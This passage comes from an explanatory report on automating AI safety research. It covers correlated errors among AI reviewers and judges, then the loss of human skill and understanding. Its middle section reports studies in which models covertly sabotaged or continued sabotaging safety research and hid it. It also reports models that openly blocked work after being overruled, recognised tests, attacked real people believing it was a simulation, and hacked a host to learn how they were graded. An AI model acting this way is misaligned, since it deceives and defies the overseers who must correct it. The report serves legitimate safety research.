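Carlsmith is nevertheless cautiously optimistic. He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve how everything else is checked. Researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. Companies have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems,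 since they also want AI to do good work in areas of medicine and business where no simple score exists.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that such experiments are worth doing but see two obstacles. First, an agent that does well on questions with known answers may do worse on questions without them, and nobody can measure the difference directly. Second, scalable oversight methods, which use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, often split a hard question into easier ones. Existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when they may all be wrong for the same reason. Whether automation is safe in the near term depends largely on the first obstacle, and the evidence so far covers only tasks that people could check.

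### Automation collapse

Instead of judging AI-written research directly, people could let agents invent safety methods and keep whichever ones produce models that behave well in tests. *Automation collapse* (2024), a post from the same institute, argues that this saves less human work than it appears to.

Someone still has to explain why a dangerous model would fail the tests. The explanation has to cover the agent that searches for methods, the resources it can use and the tests at the end. Once people have written it, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves and left the details to AI. In this sense the automated approach "collapses" into a human-designed one and needs the same safety case. A commenter on the post similarly argued that people can learn about a process by studying its design or by running it and looking at the results, but that results are evidence of safety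 only if an argument connects them to safety.

Having many methods pass the same test adds little evidence that a model is safe. If agents invent 1,000 methods that all pass, the developer still relies on a single argument that passing means a model is safe, so a flaw in that argument affects all 1,000 methods.

People could avoid the collapse by checking the agents' reasoning as well as the results, but they would then have to judge new algorithms and new kinds of experiment, which brings back the fuzzy tasks. As the commenter noted, they would also need reason to believe that an argument they find convincing is sound, even if it is very unlike any they have judged before. This doesn't show that AI-invented methods are unsafe, and the post accepts that this kind of automation might make progress much faster. It also recommends looking for simpler versions that restrict what the agent can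 do, because these are easier to analyse and may work with weaker models.

### How much 20 results are worth

Statistics offers a way to estimate how much evidence a set of overlapping studies contains. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model lies under pressure. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ. The average of the n estimates then has variance

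(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent studies would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 results and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3. With 100 results it is about 3.3. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, so at this correlation any number of results is equivalent to at most three and a third independent studies. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for decision-makers who consult several sources.

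The limit exists because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between studies. If a single study has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points, averaging 20 independent studies would reduce it to about 2.2 points. At ρ = 0.3, the typical error of the average would be about 5.8 points, and even with a million studies it would be about 5.5. An assessor who assumed the 20 studies were independent would therefore report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

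### Five checkers with one blind spot

The same thing can happen when several AI reviewers check one piece of work. Suppose five reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

Now suppose that 10% of flaws are of a kind that every checker misses. To miss 20% overall, each checker must miss one in nine of the remaining flaws, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that all five miss a flaw is then

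0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002

or about 1 in 10. Out of 10,000 flaws, about 1,000 get through instead of 3. Two checkers would already have brought the figure down to 11%, so the last three achieve almost nothing.

A developer who tested the checkers one at a time would see no difference between the two cases, because each checker misses 20% of flaws in both. To see the difference, someone has to compare which flaws each checker missed. The test must also include flaws of the kind that every checker overlooks, and the people preparing it may not know that this kind exists.

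The effective number can also overstate how much protection remains. In this example, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.44, so the five are worth about 1.8 independent checkers. The flaws missed by all of 1.8 independent checkers would be about 5% of the total, half the true figure for the five. The formula describes averages well, but not the rare cases in which every checker fails at once, which matter most for safety.

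### Measured correlations between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher when the two models came from the same company, shared a basic design or were both accurate.

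Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracy but were independent. For example, two independent models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree on 52% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3). If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with capability among 130 models, even between models from different developers.

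More recent studies have put numbers into the formula for effective results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two chatbot answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from three companies, including GPT-4o, on 568 forecasting questions.

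| Panel | Source | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, forecasting | Spiro | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Nine models, sentence pairs | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |

(The effective number for the forecasting panel comes from applying the formula to Spiro's average.)

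Hard questions can make models err together, but difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on Kohli's main set of questions. Kohli estimated this by comparing the panel with simulated independent judges who found the same questions hard. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for the independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

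The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. They were still a much better panel than the open models because they made so few errors. A second set of questions, drawn from data for training models to answer safely, was closer to safety research. On those questions, the leading models' accuracy fell to 71% and their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.60.

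All these studies used short questions with known answers. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI systems' judgements about how to design a safety experiment or interpret its results, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide to ρ for research.

### Judges that prefer similar models

Shared errors also distort scores when a model judges other models' answers. If the judge would give the same wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves.

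Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the written answers of 39 models. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects real quality, since the better models also resembled the judges more. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

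Using a different model as the judge is not enough if the two models make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues' cheating monitor is a more extreme case because it used the same model as the agents. Checking a sample of the judge's scores against human-verified answers would reveal some of the bias, but fuzzy tasks have no verified answers.

Similarity between models may also weaken a leading idea for supervising stronger models. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, much as Wen and colleagues' agents did, and the larger models improved more when the two had different strengths. The effect was much smaller, but still present, after they controlled for differences in accuracy. If leading models become more alike, training one on another's answers may help less.

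### Human researchers share mistakes too

People also learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Knight and Leveson (1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*) had 27 students at two universities each write the same anti-missile program without discussing it with each other. The programs were very reliable, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of a million tests. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than expected by chance, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

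Human research also falls short of the independence that the formula uses as its yardstick, so AI correlations should be compared with human ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, against 0.77 for the three models. At a correlation of 0.2, a crowd is worth at most five independent forecasters, while at 0.77 the limit is 1.3. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. That comparison overstates people's independence, because it treated the majority's answer as correct and so did not count mistakes that most people shared.

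Copies of one model are likely to be the most alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters, and that together they did no better than one copy. A company that runs thousands of copies of its best model as researchers could have much less variety among them than a field of a few hundred human researchers.

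Adding people to a panel of models may help less than these figures imply. Models learn from human writing, and Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, people tended to overestimate or underestimate the same subjects that the models did. The resemblance was strong (0.87) but covered only five subjects. If models have learned human blind spots, a human reviewer will miss some of the same mistakes.

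### Mixing different models

A company could try to reduce shared mistakes by using models from several developers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. They then ran a million tests on the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance.

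Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three failed none. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than one test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports similar results for twelve models on 224 coding problems. Combining five models by majority vote gave less than half of the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed.

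Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Using more varied models cannot fix an ambiguous specification. In safety research, the same problem would arise if one person gave every agent a badly framed question or a misleading definition of deception.

Choosing models by company is also a poor way to get variety. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three of Google's Gemini models were. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on general questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety questions. But the best three models alone scored 93.3% on the general questions, so greater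 independence does not always make a panel more accurate.

Using a mix of models is therefore worthwhile, and researchers should measure the benefit on a sample with known answers instead of assuming it. A mix may be hardest to arrange where it matters most, when a company is assessing an unreleased model, because the company may not want to show its code and results to a competitor's system.

### Proofs and held-out tests

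A different kind of check can catch mistakes that another model might share. If 20 copies of a model write 20 proofs and a proof checker accepts them all, the copies' similarity doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid. But the copies could all have misread the problem in the same way, so the formal statements may not match what people meant.

Held-out tests, such as Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark, are tests that the researchers or agents have not seen while doing the work. They apply to far more of safety research than proofs do. Suppose the developer in the five-checker example replaces one checker with an experiment that exposes half of the flaws that every checker misses. The share of flaws that get through would fall from 10% to about 5%, whereas adding fifty more checkers of the old kind would leave it at 10%.

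A hidden test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the research does. A hidden test of honesty will catch a method that works only on the examples the agents saw, but not a misunderstanding of honesty that the agents share with the people who wrote the test. This gap, which *Automation collapse* identifies, exists because a test result supports a safety claim only when combined with an argument about what the test measures.

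People have written the tests in the alignment experiments so far, which has kept the tests at least partly separate from the agents' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design the measures of success as well as automation advances. If an agent's measure of honesty has a flaw that reviewers miss, every later study that uses the measure will have the same flaw, including studies by other models and by people.

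## Would AI systems sabotage safety research?

Mistakes that AI systems share can mislead a safety assessment even when every system is trying to help. A misaligned system might also sabotage research, and it would have the most reason to sabotage safety research.

### Motive and opportunity

A model could have a reason to sabotage safety research if it picked up an aim in training that its developer would want to remove. Safety research is how the developer would discover the aim and learn to train it out of the model or its successors. The model could pursue almost any such aim for longer if that research failed. Sabotaging a billing system would not have this benefit. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests that a model might sabotage safety research if it has learned to protect what it and later models can do, even at the expense of the job its developer built it for.

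Models already have the opportunity to sabotage safety research, since they help build and test their successors. Anthropic's alignment researchers, who tested the company's auditing methods in January 2026, say this work includes generating training data and monitoring other agents. A model that skewed the assessment of a new model could affect the next generation as well as itself.

Only some kinds of misalignment would give a model a motive to sabotage safety research. Sycophancy, for example, gives a model no reason to protect itself from researchers. The model would need an aim that persists across tasks, and would have to understand that the research it is working on threatens that aim. The aim could be self-preservation, but a model could also decide to stop a particular experiment because it objects on moral grounds.

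### How sabotage differs from error

An AI system might sabotage research by withholding effort or slanting the results. Any single case could look exactly like an honest mistake, but sabotage would be concentrated in the work that matters, while honest mistakes can occur more or less anywhere.

A risk report might rely on 200 pieces of work, ten of which could each reverse its conclusion. An honest agent that gets four of the 200 wrong at random would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one of those ten wrong, and its mistake could well make the model look more dangerous than it is. A saboteur can choose which piece to get wrong and in which direction, so it needs to spoil only one.

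A saboteur would also consider how people check the work and favour the kinds of fault they tend to miss. A good track record on routine work is a fair guide to how often an agent will make honest mistakes on important work, but it is less reassuring about sabotage, because a saboteur might work honestly for months until a task threatened something it cared about.

### UK AISI's tests

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), by Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the institute. They tested four Claude models: Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both before release, and the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

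Each model played a research agent inside a leading AI company and had to carry out a whole task without human help. The models worked in Claude Code, while a system built on the auditing tool Petri simulated their surroundings. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, its method, and whether it threatened the model's continued operation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the evaluation method, explains that some tasks leave out this threat so that researchers can measure its effect on behaviour.

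None of the four models sabotaged research unprompted. AI judges flagged a few runs, but human reviewers found that the judges were mistaken. An earlier round of tests on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 also found no sabotage, although models in that round often refused to help with safety research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 rarely refused.

Mythos Preview left tasks unfinished in about a third of runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in about 14%. The models typically stopped before a step that would be hard to undo, such as launching a training run, and openly left that step to a person. This could be a sign of withheld effort, but a careful employee might also do it.

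A second test examined what models do when sabotage is already under way. The researchers had another model generate realistic records of an agent starting to undermine a project. They cut each record off partway and gave it to the tested model as if it were that model's own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. A model that didn't continue may still have ignored the damage, so these rates don't measure how often the models fixed it.

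Mythos Preview also concealed its sabotage more often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did. In cases where a model continued sabotage and the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless while reasoning otherwise 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the other two models. UK AISI does not know what causes the difference.

The continuation rates are weaker evidence about ordinary use than the zero rate of unprompted sabotage, since a model may never encounter a history of sabotage. But companies run several models on the same projects, so one might inherit work that another had begun to sabotage. UK AISI also suggests that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but it considers the relationship unclear.

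### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would pass all of these tests. When asked, every model the institute tested could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use. This shows that the models can recognise the tests, but not that they were thinking about being tested while they worked. However, Opus 4.7 raised the possibility of a test on its own in about 22% of the runs that tested for unprompted sabotage. It was also the only model that never continued sabotage, so its result, the most reassuring of the four, may also be the least reliable.

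Sabotage tests could be much less informative if the model recognises them as tests. If a model commits no sabotage in 300 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate in such situations is below about 1%. But suppose it recognises 270 of those runs as tests and always behaves well in them. Then only the other 30 are evidence of how it acts when it believes the work is real, and 30 clean runs rule out only rates above about 10%. If it recognises all 300, they put no limit on how often it would sabotage work it believes is real.

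Tests can still catch models that sabotage openly. In the January study, Anthropic's researchers checked whether their pre-release audit could find models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three of these models and cleared two harmless ones. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to miss similar open sabotage, but the study didn't cover models trained to conceal it.

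### Evidence on other and newer models

The four models that UK AISI tested for sabotage in 2026 all came from Anthropic, and it does not appear to have published a later round of tests on newer models. The closest evidence on a wider range of models is the July study by Lynch and colleagues, who ran 12 models from six companies through one simulated alignment project, 20 times each. In the scenario, the model learned that it had already objected to an experiment out of concern for AI welfare and that colleagues had overruled it.

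Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of its 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never did in a combined 200 runs, but many of them interfered openly, blocking or changing the work without permission and then telling the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in five. Open interference is a failure to follow instructions, but the researchers at least know that they can't use the result.

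The comparison between models is rough. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another version might have led a different model to sabotage the research. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that sabotaged one run in ten would still sabotage none of 20 about 12% of the time. The result does show that a widely used model can covertly sabotage safety research in a simulation when its situation gives it a motive, without anyone training or instructing it to.

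Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the project in seven of the 12 runs where its output mentioned that it might be in a test, and in four of the eight runs where it didn't. The sabotage in those eight runs is a reason not to dismiss the result as play-acting.

A real incident is another reason not to dismiss such behaviour. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The incident did not involve research sabotage, but it shows that a model can wrongly believe it is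 in a test, and that this belief may serve as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model says it has recognised the simulation.

### METR's judgement of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from misalignment "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The rating covers catastrophic harm of any kind, not only sabotage of research. Anthropic argued, much as it had in February, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities or severe undetected misalignment. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

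Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

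The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The review's reasoning matters more here than its verdict, because a low rating that depends on limited capabilities becomes harder to defend as models get stronger.

METR's March review, which also accepted Anthropic's risk rating for Claude Opus 4.6, had a similar weakness. METR objected mainly that the model might have weakened the alignment assessment by recognising that it was being tested, and noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is decent evidence against open and dramatic misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against research sabotage, which might cause no visible incident for a long time.

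### Is ordinary error the larger problem?

Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI system deliberately sabotaging safety research outside a simulation. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) accepts that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though it notes that some have shown signs of covert underperformance. Ordinary faults such as invented citations are common in automated research, so an hour spent looking for them will almost certainly turn up more problems than an hour spent looking for sabotage.

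Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give a more general reason for calm in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They discuss several recent incidents, including one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They see these incidents primarily as security failures and think known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They add that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If sabotage of research develops in the same way, clumsy early attempts should give people time to respond.

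That hope depends on somebody noticing the early attempts. Researchers measure an auditor's ability to do this using AUROC, the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In a 2026 benchmark of altered research code, the best AI auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77, and people with AI help did slightly worse. Shenoy and colleagues had a human expert play the saboteur across whole projects. The best AI model scored about 0.74 in that test, while people with AI help scored 0.59, which is not reliably better than guessing.

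Sabotage is presumably much rarer in practice than in these studies, so even more of an auditor's flags would be false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of their human auditors' flags would be correct. The study is small, with 22 project records from a single saboteur who already knew the honest results, and its findings apply more to future expert-level systems than to today's. Still, if auditors are this poor at detecting sabotage, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened.

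Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, which is when safety research takes place. They also concede that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions.

For now, ordinary error probably does more damage than sabotage, and most checking effort should go to it. Some of that effort also helps against sabotage, since a hidden test can expose a false result whether or not anyone intended it. The two problems differ most in what a developer must do after finding a bad result. An accidental bug may need only a local repair, but evidence of sabotage would cast doubt on everything the same model had worked on, and the developer would have to trace that work before relying on any safety assessment that used it.

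## What do people stop understanding when AI does the work?

As AI systems do more of the research, people may lose the knowledge they need to find faults in it, whether accidental or deliberate. For example, a reviewer who has never written a training program may not notice that one is wrong.

### Skill, project knowledge and theory

When AI does the work, people can lose skill, project knowledge and theory. Skill is the ability to do a kind of work, such as debugging a program or designing a fair comparison. Project knowledge is familiarity with a particular codebase or experiment, including the shortcuts the team took and the results that looked odd. Theory here means researchers' understanding of why their field's results hold, which lets them predict where a method will fail.

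Suppose an AI system writes a program that scores how often a model deceives people. A reviewer needs skill to spot that the program counts some honest answers as lies. They need project knowledge to notice that it drops every conversation the model refused to continue, and that there were hundreds of these. They need theory to judge whether a low score means the model will be honest in real use. Routine code review depends mostly on skill and project knowledge, while an overall safety assessment depends heavily on theory.

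An experienced programmer's skill probably fades slowly, and practice can bring it back, but knowledge of a particular project may never form. If an agent builds an experiment overnight, nobody on the team knows how it works the next morning, although someone can still read the code. Gaps in theory are the hardest to notice, because researchers can keep getting results without understanding why a method works. These gaps tend to show only when the method stops working. For example, Wen and colleagues' label-correcting method produced no measurable gain on a full-scale model, and they could only suggest possible reasons.

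### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. The study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), found that they used Claude in about 60% of their work. But they supervised or checked most of what Claude did, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

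Some of them worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would recognise the danger.

Several people said they were losing project knowledge. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the bug, so the person learns much less. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask AI. Junior staff also asked senior colleagues fewer questions, although one senior engineer thought juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

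Others were less concerned. One said their skills were certainly fading but would return if they needed them. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A few did some tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

The study is good evidence of what staff were worried about, but weak evidence that they had lost any skills, because nobody tested those skills. Responses were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at the time. They have since handed over much more of their work, so they probably get even less practice now.

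### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered debugging, reading code and the library's concepts, all of which Shen and Tamkin consider important for checking AI-written code. They left out writing code, partly because people can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search.

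The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 points. The measured gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because people without AI had more practice fixing errors. They typically ran into three during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

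Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
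| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Even so, the lowest scores came from people who relied on AI for checking, which is worrying because safety teams are under pressure to do the same.

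The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work fast on a library they might never use again. Researchers have more reason to learn the tools they depend on. But a modern agent leaves people much less to do than a chat assistant does, and Shen and Tamkin expect that to make the loss larger.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes other experiments, which had mixed results. In a trial with about a thousand school students, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable loss. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without AI, mainly among those who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Fan concludes that existing studies can't show whether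 AI is eroding skills across the population.

### Experienced doctors

Many safety researchers learned their skills before AI could do the work, so they are more like experienced doctors than students. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

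In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop may have other causes, because the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to them at random. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Since such systems usually raise detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but patients can differ in other ways.

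*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference well within the range expected by chance. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but showed no significant change after the AI period.

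The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost some of their attentiveness but kept their skill. Even temporary harm would matter for safety research, where people use AI every day and then try to catch its mistakes, much as the Polish doctors alternated between examinations with and without it.

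### Illusions of understanding

Researchers can learn from a test that they have lost a skill, but they may not realise that they lack theory. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett make this argument about science in general in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They point out that everyone relies on knowledge held by other people. This lets a group know far more than any member, but people tend to mistake others' understanding for their own. In one experiment, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Other studies found a similar effect when people searched the internet or answered test questions with AI.

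Messeri and Crockett think scientists will make the same mistake with AI tools they treat as trusted colleagues. They describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which researchers believe they understand something more deeply than they do. An accurate model can lead to this illusion because it can predict a result without explaining it. For example, a safety team whose training method halves a deception score might wrongly believe it knows what causes deception.

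Researchers might also develop an "illusion of exploratory breadth", where they mistake the questions that AI tools can study for all the questions there are. Agents have made rapid progress on alignment failures that have benchmarks. A steady supply of such results could make the field look thorough while people neglect failures that no benchmark measures. Finally, the "illusion of objectivity" is the mistaken belief that an AI tool has no viewpoint, when its training data and its developers' choices shape its output. This belief can make a model judge's score look like a neutral measurement.

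Messeri and Crockett argue that better models would not solve the problem, because it arises from how people decide whom and what to trust. More convincing tools could even make it worse. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose using AI in research, and they see little risk in having it write code that a researcher could have written unaided. But this assumes the researcher already has the skill, which newcomers who start with AI may never acquire.

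The argument explains well how researchers in a field could lose their understanding of its results without noticing. The evidence that this happens is weaker, because the supporting experiments measured how individuals judged their own knowledge, not whether understanding within a field declined over time.

### The mathematicians' declaration

In mathematics, this worry has become a public dispute. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding (Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). Famous problems used to be good markers of progress because whoever solved one had usually found a new method.

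The medallists also argued that understanding takes time and contact between people, and that the threat extends to intellectual work in general (홍, 2026, *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*). OpenAI had just announced that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds each, one person would need 7,500 hours, or almost four working years, to read them all.

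People can learn from an attempt that fails. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He made no progress on the theorem, but he found a general rule about the differences between successive powers. If he had been able to ask for a proof, he might never have looked at those differences.

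Losing theory would do more damage in safety research than in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody understands. No program can confirm that a model is safe, so people have to judge whether the tests reflect real use, and without theory they have little basis for that judgement.

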